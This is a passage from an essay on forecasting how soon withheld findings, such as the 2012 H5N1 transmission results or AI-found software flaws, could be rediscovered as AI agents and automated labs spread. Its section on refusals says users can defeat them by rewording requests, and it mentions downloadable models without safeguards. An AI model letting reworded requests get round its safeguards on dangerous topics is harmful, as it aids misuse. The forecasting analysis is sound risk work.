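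In December 2011 a US biosecurity advisory board recommended that the journals publish both results as redacted findings, with the conclusions but without the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Opponents replied that health officials needed those details to watch for dangerous changes in wild viruses. Kawaoka also argued that redaction would not stop a determined person, because enough information was already public.

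The board's plan required a way to share the details with people with a legitimate need for them, but nobody had set up a workable system. After reviewing revised papers in March 2012, the board voted to support full publication of both, unanimously for Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May, and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

The dispute caused the seven-week gap between the two papers, so the gap doesn't show how far apart the discoveries were. We also can't tell how soon a third team would have followed, because influenza researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend such experiments and did not resume them for about a year. But both teams had their results before the dispute began, so the difficulty of the work had not kept either result unique.

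### More ideas than experiments

AI is giving many scientists more ideas than they can test. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages of research, such as experiments and data collection, according to Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. The scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

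Checking AI output also uses up some of the time that AI saves. Codreanu told Hall that 46% of the scientists who save time with AI spend more than a quarter of the saved time checking the output.

Suppose a laboratory has ten ideas a month and can test eight. If AI doubles the number of ideas, the laboratory still tests eight, and the share it tests falls from 80% to 40%. It will reach a given finding sooner only if it gets better at choosing what to test. Codreanu and colleagues also report a shift towards safer questions, which may make a surprising result less likely.

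A backlog of untested ideas may include the restricted finding itself. If experiments suddenly became much cheaper, laboratories could work through years of these ideas, and rediscovery rates could jump. *When Scientific Cognition Is No Longer Scarce* (2026) considers a future in which AI does nearly all scientific computer work better and more cheaply than people. Physical evidence would then be one of the main limits on research, so progress would depend heavily on the speed of automated laboratories.

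These laboratories are improving quickly. In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks announced that GPT-5 had designed 36,000 experiments for robots to run. MedBound Times reports that people set the goal and the model used each round of results to plan the next, which cut the cost of producing a protein by 40%. In November *Nature* published a description of AutoDNA, a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University that turns requests in plain language into molecular biology experiments. In one demonstration it stored digital information in DNA and recovered it accurately. The Chinese news report *人工智能原生科学实验室AutoDNA装置问世* (江, 2026) says this took 11,382 hardware operations.

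AutoDNA still needed a lot of human help. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents*, notes that people built the laboratory, prepared the chemicals, replaced supplies and dealt with some equipment failures. AutoDNA worked only with DNA and similar molecules, not with cells or animals. Chalmers' *Från hypotes och experiment till nya upptäckter* (2026) describes a robot scientist that does work with simple living cells. It identifies questions about baker's yeast, proposes experiments and evaluates the results.

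Fast experiments can also mislead an agent. Google Research's *Grounding AI agents in biological reality* describes agents that design molecules, test them with laboratory robots and learn from the results. *AI智能体自主完成湿实验室闭环测试* (张, 2026) reports that in one search the system initially identified a molecule as better, but control experiments showed that it did not actually recognise its target. The system changed its design rules and did better in the next round. Scientists still had to review the designs and supervise the robots.

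James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told Hall that automated laboratories are mostly limited to some chemistry experiments and that work with animals is much harder to automate. Google DeepMind also notes that automation cannot make cells grow faster. Automated laboratories are therefore likely to be able to reach restricted findings in chemistry and molecular biology well before findings that depend on animal experiments.

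### What do experts predict about biological risk?

Another way to forecast is to ask people who know the field. In a Forecasting Research Institute study, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025) asked 46 experts and 22 skilled general forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic that would kill more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk for 2028 at 0.3%, and at 1.5% if AI could match a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test.

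The experts also thought safeguards could remove most of the added risk. In a scenario where AI enabled half of non-experts to make an influenza virus, their median estimate of the risk was 1.25%. It fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against misuse and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders.

These numbers measure harm, not rediscovery. Someone could rediscover a dangerous result and never use it, or cause an epidemic with a virus that scientists have known about for decades. The estimates may help a holder judge how much rediscovery would matter, but not when it will happen.

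These estimates are also nearly impossible to check directly. The chance of no such epidemic in 2028 is 99.7% on the lower estimate and 98.5% on the higher one, so a year without such an epidemic would hardly help anyone decide which was right.

The Forecasting Research Institute has checked predictions about nearer events. Most of the experts and forecasters it surveyed expected that AI would not match the virologists it was compared with until after 2030. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey.

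Forecasters made the opposite error in the trial with novices. Before the results were known, Parry and colleagues asked 77 people to predict what share of novices with language models would complete all three tasks. The median prediction was 27%, about five times the actual 5.2%. Virologists were the least accurate, with a median of 40%, and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, were the most accurate, with 16%. Forecasters had therefore underestimated AI on a written test and overestimated it in the laboratory, so a single correction for optimism or pessimism would not have fixed both errors.

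After learning the trial's results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.2%. Their original estimates varied widely, with the middle half ranging from 0.005% to 1%.

Someone who holds a restricted finding cannot ask a panel of forecasters about it without disclosing it. But they could ask when AI agents will manage a harmless task that needs similar skills, then compare the forecasts with what happens. Parry and colleagues' forecasters have already made similar predictions. They expect that if someone repeats the trial with 2026 models, 7% of novices with language models will complete the three tasks, rising to 11% by 2030.

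## How would a forecast for AI agents be calculated?

Someone who can't describe a restricted finding to a panel of forecasters can still break the forecast into parts and test some of them on harmless work. For research agents, the four parts are the number of attempts agents make in a year, the share that address the right question, the chance that such an attempt succeeds, and the chance that somebody recognises and confirms the success.

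### The four parts of the rate

Call these numbers *N*, *a*, *p* and *c*. The expected number of confirmed rediscoveries in a year is

*h* = *N* × *a* × *p* × *c*.

Suppose agents make 10,000 attempts a year in some field, one in 1,000 addresses the right question, 5% of those succeed, and somebody confirms 40% of the successes. Then *h* is 0.2. If confirmed successes arrive at random, the chance of at least one in the year is 1 − e^(−0.2), or about 18%.

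Human data are most useful for estimating *a*. People choose most of the questions that agents work on, and agents that choose their own mostly pick questions already in the literature. If many people were working on a question before the discovery, agents are probably working on it too. Human base rates also give the chance that a person makes the same discovery without an agent. But *N* depends on budgets and prices, and only tests of AI can measure *p*, because a problem that is hard for people may be easy for an agent, or the reverse. The blind tests described earlier measure something close to *p*, but in too few fields to give a general figure.

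Figures for *c* are scarce outside software. Anthropic (2026) publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in other people's programs. By 22 May, Claude Mythos Preview had produced 23,019 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and confirmed 1,726, or 91%, but more than nine in ten candidates had not been through that review. Over a short period, *c* can therefore depend more on how many people are available to check than on how often the agent is right. Someone looking for one particular result would check the promising candidates first, which would raise *c*.

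### Why not multiply the human rate by a speed-up?

A simple forecast would multiply the human rate by however much AI has accelerated research. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Doubling a human rate of 2% a year gives 4%, which cuts the median wait from 34 years to 17.

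That estimate covers one company's work on AI, and the speed-up in microbiology or cryptography may be different. It is also hard to derive a speed-up from tests of what agents can do. In a note on the limits of time horizons, METR (2026) explains that doing so requires knowing how long people spend prompting an AI, waiting for it, checking its output and writing code themselves, which would require screen recordings or similar records.

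Even a perfectly measured speed-up would mislead, because it averages over findings that agents can reach and findings that they can't. Suppose people have a 2% chance a year of rediscovering each finding in a group. Agents then arrive that can reach one in five of the findings. They have a 90% chance a year of rediscovering each of those and no chance of rediscovering the rest.

| Year after the agents arrive | Share of remaining findings rediscovered | Apparent speed-up over people alone |
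|---|---|---|
| First | 19.6% | 10 times |
| Second | 4.2% | 2 times |
| Third | 2.2% | 1.1 times |

No single multiplier fits these three years or any individual finding. Agents would probably rediscover a finding within their reach in a few months, but the median wait for one beyond their reach would still be 34 years.

### The apple-picking model

Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, describe this pattern with a person and a robot picking apples from the same tree. Price's blindfolded pickers could reach any apple. Here the person can reach the whole tree, but the robot can reach only a share λ of the apples, the low ones. The share of apples left on the tree is

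λe^(−*r*_H*x*_H − *r*_A*x*_A) + (1 − λ)e^(−*r*_H*x*_H),

where *x*_H and *x*_A are the amounts spent on human and agent searching, and *r*_H and *r*_A are the rates at which each finds unpicked apples. The first term covers the low apples, which both can pick, and the second covers the high ones, which only people can pick. Spending more on agents shrinks the first term towards zero and does nothing to the second, so agents make fast progress and then stall.

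Cheap agents are still worth using before people. If agents can reach 30% of the findings, at one-fiftieth of what people would cost, a searcher with enough money should run agents until they have found about 95% of those, then switch to people. An adversary looking for a restricted finding would probably do the same.

Cunningham and Shetty built the model to explain progress in AI research, but it also applies to a single finding of unknown difficulty. In that case, λ is the chance that the finding is within reach, and the formula gives the chance that nobody has rediscovered it.

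When a better model comes out, λ rises and the search starts again. Suppose agents that can reach 30% of findings have searched thoroughly without making a particular one. A new model then raises the reach to 40%. The chance that the finding is among those newly within reach is

(0.40 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 14%.

If the new agents search as thoroughly, most of that 14% falls in the weeks after the release. The hazard rate changes in steps as new models are released, so a year without a rediscovery by one model is only weak evidence that the next model won't make one.

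The evidence for the model comes mostly from observations by people who use agents. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had an agent try about 700 changes to the training of a small language model over two days. About 20 helped, and together they made training about 11% more efficient, but they were adjustments rather than new ideas. The mathematician Terence Tao said that AI had helped solve about 50 of Erdős's problems and that about 600 remained, which people were then solving one or two at a time. He expected a few more to be solved after the next big advance in the models. In August, OpenAI solved three Erdős problems with a stronger model, which fits that expectation.

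The model is a simplification, and its numbers are rough. Cunningham and Shetty put the agents' contribution to a well-studied problem in March 2026 at about a week of professional work in one place and about a month in another. They expect overall progress to look smooth, because new models and scaffolds arrive often and each human discovery can bring others within an agent's reach. Sudden jumps matter more to someone guarding a single finding, because it can go from out of reach to within reach in one release.

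### How much do repeated attempts help?

If every finding has a 1% chance per attempt, 1,000 independent attempts almost surely succeed:

1 − 0.99^1,000 ≈ 0.99996.

Now suppose that one finding in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the other nine have none. The average is still 1%, but for a finding picked at random the chance of success in 1,000 attempts is

0.1 × (1 − 0.9^1,000) ≈ 0.10.

The attempts are correlated because the finding's difficulty affects all of them. After the first hundred or so failures, further attempts add almost nothing.

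Real findings probably lie between these extremes. The last column below spreads the chances smoothly, using what statisticians call a beta distribution (here with parameters 0.1 and 9.9). Most findings have a chance very near zero and a few have a high one, but the average is again 1%:

| Attempts | All findings at 1% | One in ten at 10%, the rest at zero | Smooth spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
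| 10 | 10% | 7% | 7% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% | 22% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 10% | 37% |

With the smooth spread, even 10,000 attempts succeed only about half the time.

In tests, an agent's results on repeated attempts at the same task are strongly correlated. METR, which gives each agent several tries at every task, describes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* how GPT-5 did on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, close to the length at which it succeeds half the time. GPT-5 always solved about a third of the tasks, always failed another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 26 AI systems and 228 tasks. In 83% of cases, a system's repeated runs at a task all succeeded or all failed, compared with the roughly 60% expected if the runs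 were independent.

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that over thousands of attempts, the chance of continued failure on any single mathematics problem fell exponentially, as in the first column of the table. The average over 128 problems fell far more slowly, because a few problems had such a small chance of being solved on each attempt that they stayed unsolved. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives the same slow decline for any set of problems with enough very hard ones. After *k* attempts, the share unsolved is roughly proportional to *k*^(−α). If α is 0.1, as in the smooth column, ten times as many attempts reduce the unsolved share by only about a fifth.

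A holder can estimate this spread from harmless problems. *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) fits a beta distribution to the results of a small number of attempts and uses it to predict the result of many more. It recommends using most of the attempts on the hardest problems, since easy ones provide almost no information about success over many attempts. The method assumes that each attempt starts afresh. An agent that keeps notes on its failures could therefore do better than the method predicts. So could a group using several companies' models, although those models fail on some of the same problems.

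### Can a time horizon give a date?

Time horizons seem to offer a shortcut, because they rise steadily and come in familiar units. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the longest horizon of public models at 27 hours and found that horizons double about every 3.6 months. Suppose a holder thinks an expert would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to reach a restricted finding. The number of doublings required is

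log₂(2,000 / 27) ≈ 6.2,

and 6.2 × 3.6 is about 22 months, so public models would get there in autumn 2028.

Ordinary measurement error shifts this date by only a few months. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzed the trend and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% however it was calculated, which shifts the date by about two months. The horizons themselves could be too high or too low by a factor of 2.3, which would shift the date by about four months.

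The choice of tasks matters much more. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared horizons estimated from benchmarks with OpenAI's records of work that its researchers hand to agents. At a success rate of 80%, the benchmark horizon was 33 times as long as the one from OpenAI's records. If the same ratio applied to the 27 hours, the wait would grow from 22 months to just over 40, even with the same doubling time. Naam argues that real-world horizons are growing more slowly, which would lengthen the wait further. Some of the gap may exist because researchers gave agents tasks that nobody could have completed.

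The calculation also extrapolates the trend far beyond the evidence. METR's older tasks took people at most about 30 hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that, within that range, longer tasks were usually harder for AI systems, but difficulty hardly increased with length between two and 30 minutes. They see no reason in principle why the relationship should hold for tasks much longer than 30 hours. Horizons could grow quickly through one range of task lengths and stall in another.

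Even if the trend held exactly, 22 months would be the time until agents complete half of a set of well-specified 2,000-hour tasks, not the time until a discovery. The restricted finding might belong to the half they always fail. The agent would also have no specification for a withheld finding. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI and that its staff judged none of the designs useful. Choosing what to work on may improve more slowly than carrying out the work.

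Rediscovery could also come much earlier. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a 1,000-hour task, because many people or agents could do them at once. If the original team spent its 2,000 hours on 200 ideas that took ten hours each to test, and only the last one worked, then today's agents can already do each piece. An agent could also complete a much longer task by luck. If the odds of success halve each time a task doubles in length, a model with a 27-hour horizon would complete a 2,000-hour task about 1.3% of the time, so 100 independent attempts would have about a 74% chance of at least one success. The correlations described above would lower that figure, perhaps by a lot.

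### A worked forecast

As a harmless, invented example, suppose a team finds a rule that lets a railway yard sort its wagons with 10% fewer moves. The team wants to know the chance that someone will rediscover the rule within three years. The middle estimates are as follows.

Agents make 50,000 attempts at scheduling problems in the first year, and one in 1,000 addresses this question, which gives 50 relevant attempts. If the finding is within reach, each has a 4% chance of success, and somebody recognises and confirms half of the successes. So

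*h* = 50,000 × 0.001 × 0.04 × 0.5 = 1.

Costs halve every year while spending stays the same, so the number of attempts doubles each year, and *h* is 1, 2 and 4 in the three years. The chance that the finding is within reach is 20% for this year's models, 35% for next year's and 50% for the third year's. People working without agents have a 3% chance of finding the rule each year.

A finding that is within reach from the start faces 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 expected successes, so it escapes with probability e^(−7), less than 0.1%. One that comes within reach in the second year faces six, and in the third year four. The chance that agents have not found the rule after three years is

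0.20e^(−7) + 0.15e^(−6) + 0.15e^(−4) + 0.50 ≈ 0.503.

The probability that people also miss it for three years is 0.97^3, or 0.913. Multiplying this by the probability that the agents miss it gives a 46% chance that neither finds it, so the chance of rediscovery within three years is 54%. The human rate alone would give 9%.

The next table changes one input at a time and keeps the others at their middle values:

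| Input | Low | Middle | High | Chance of rediscovery within three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of being within reach, by year | 5%, 10%, 15% | 20%, 35%, 50% | 60%, 75%, 90% | 22% to 91% |
| Share of attempts on the right question | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | 29% to 54% |
| Attempts in the first year | 10,000 | 50,000 | 250,000 | 40% to 54% |
| Success per attempt, if within reach | 1% | 4% | 16% | 43% to 54% |
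| Human rate per year | 1% | 3% | 10% | 51% to 63% |
| Share of successes confirmed | 25% | 50% | 90% | 51% to 54% |

The chance is 3% with every input at its low value and 93% with every input at its high value. Most of that spread comes from the input for whether the rule is within reach. Once it is, there are enough attempts that somebody almost certainly finds it, so raising the number of attempts or their success rate changes the chance little.

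This depends on outsiders asking the question. If only one attempt in a million addressed it, the chance of rediscovery within three years would be 9.0%, barely above the 8.7% from people alone, however capable the agents were. For a finding that nobody suspects, the most important input is therefore the share of attempts that address the right question, which is hard to measure.

The team can test whether the rule is within reach by privately giving the question to the best available model. Suppose 100 attempts all fail. If the rule were within reach and each attempt had a 4% chance of finding it, that would happen only 1.7% of the time, so the chance that this year's models can reach it drops from 20% to about 0.4%. The risk in the first year falls from 15% to 3%. But the three-year risk falls only from 54% to 43%, because most of it comes from models that don't exist yet. The team would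 need to repeat the test with each new model.

### Costs, refusals and unreleased models

Falling costs account for a small part of the forecast. If the number of attempts stayed level instead of doubling each year, the three-year chance would be 47% rather than 54%. Falling costs would matter more for a result that takes an expensive run to reach. Anthropic's *discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Claude Mythos Preview found an attack on HAWK, a proposed digital signature standard, at a cost of about $100,000. At that price, $10 million buys 100 attempts. If the price halves each year, the same money buys 400 attempts two years later.

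AI companies can train their models to refuse dangerous requests. If they did this for the wagon rule and their models refused 90% of relevant requests, the chance of rediscovery within two years would fall from 36% to 13%. But suppose someone releases an equally capable, downloadable model without safeguards at the start of the third year. By the end of that year the chance would be 54%, the same as if the models had never refused. In this example refusals delay rediscovery by about two years, which could be enough time to finish a defence. The delay would be shorter if users could get past refusals by rewording their requests, and refusals would not affect a company's own researchers, who may have versions without safeguards.

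Unreleased models are harder to include because outsiders can't test them. The first-year chance of rediscovery would be 29% instead of 15% if companies' internal models already had the reach that public ones will have next year, and if the companies made as many relevant attempts as everyone else combined. An outside forecaster has little basis for choosing such numbers. METR had unusual access to Anthropic's internal data, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that the company redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

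When such information comes out, forecasts can change a lot at once. Lifland and colleagues forecast when AI systems will be so good at AI research that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than the AI. Before METR's assessment, the member of the group who expected this soonest gave it a 50% chance before 2029. Five days after the assessment, all of them thought it would probably happen in 2027. A holder outside the leading companies should expect similar jumps and leave a margin for them.

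### How could anyone check these forecasts?

People usually check a forecast by publishing it and waiting, but publishing a forecast about a restricted finding might reveal the finding. The holder of the finding can instead publish a cryptographic hash, a short code computed from a text. Nobody can feasibly work out the text from the code or write a different text with the same code. The text contains the finding, the forecast and some random characters, which prevent outsiders from guessing it. Once secrecy ends, anyone can check that the text matches the hash.

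Anthropic already does something similar for software flaws. Its public ledger lists a hash for each flaw and adds details as the maintainers learn of the flaw and fix it. The ledger does not contain forecasts. Its "date committed" comes from the company's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed or listed the hash, so an outsider can be sure only that the text existed by the day the hash appeared in public.

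If a company recorded a hash of every finding in advance, a ledger like this would also include the secrets that nobody rediscovers, which are mostly missing from the historical record. But hashes can't be used to tell whether two companies hold the same finding, because differently worded descriptions of it produce unrelated hashes. Someone both companies trust would have to compare the texts.

A forecaster could also test the calculation on secrets that are now public. For example, they could use only what was known in 1973 to estimate how long Cocks's method would stay unique, then compare the estimate with the actual 3.4 years. But the forecaster already knows the answer, and there are few such cases. Recent software flaws are more useful. A company could give last year's models the code in which it found flaws this year, use the results to forecast when outsiders would report each flaw,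 and compare those forecasts with the actual report dates. A similar test on HAWK could check whether models released before the attack could have found it, and how often.

Checking a forecast also requires a scoring rule. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If somebody rediscovers the wagon rule within three years, the 54% forecast scores (1 − 0.54)^2, or 0.21, and the 9% forecast from human data scores 0.83. If nobody does, the scores are 0.29 and 0.01. The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, so forecasters get the best average score by reporting the probability they believe.

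For dangerous findings, the logarithmic score may be a better choice than the Brier score because it penalises false confidence more heavily. It is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Suppose two forecasters put the chance of rediscovery at 1% and 10%, and it happens. Their Brier scores are fairly close, at 0.98 and 0.81, but their logarithmic scores are 4.6 and 2.3, so the more confident forecaster does twice as badly. The heavier penalty suits the holder of the finding, who might not have prepared a defence at all if told the chance was 1%.

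One outcome can't show whether a forecaster is any good, and a hundred outcomes may be only as informative as a few independent ones if a single new model reaches many of the findings at once. Nguyen and Fithian had a similar problem with related tasks, so they grouped their 228 tasks into 79 families and tested each prediction on families left out when fitting it. Rediscovery forecasts could likewise be grouped by the model release that settled them.

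Forecasters also have to agree beforehand on how the forecast will be judged. In early 2026 Ajeya Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, and within weeks wrote *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. By May, METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The 27 hours it reported in November came from a new, harder set of tasks, so it is debatable whether the original forecast was too low or nearly right. The holder of a restricted finding should write down in advance whether a different method or a partial result would count as rediscovery. Someone may also rediscover the finding and keep it secret, in which case a correct forecast would be scored as a miss.
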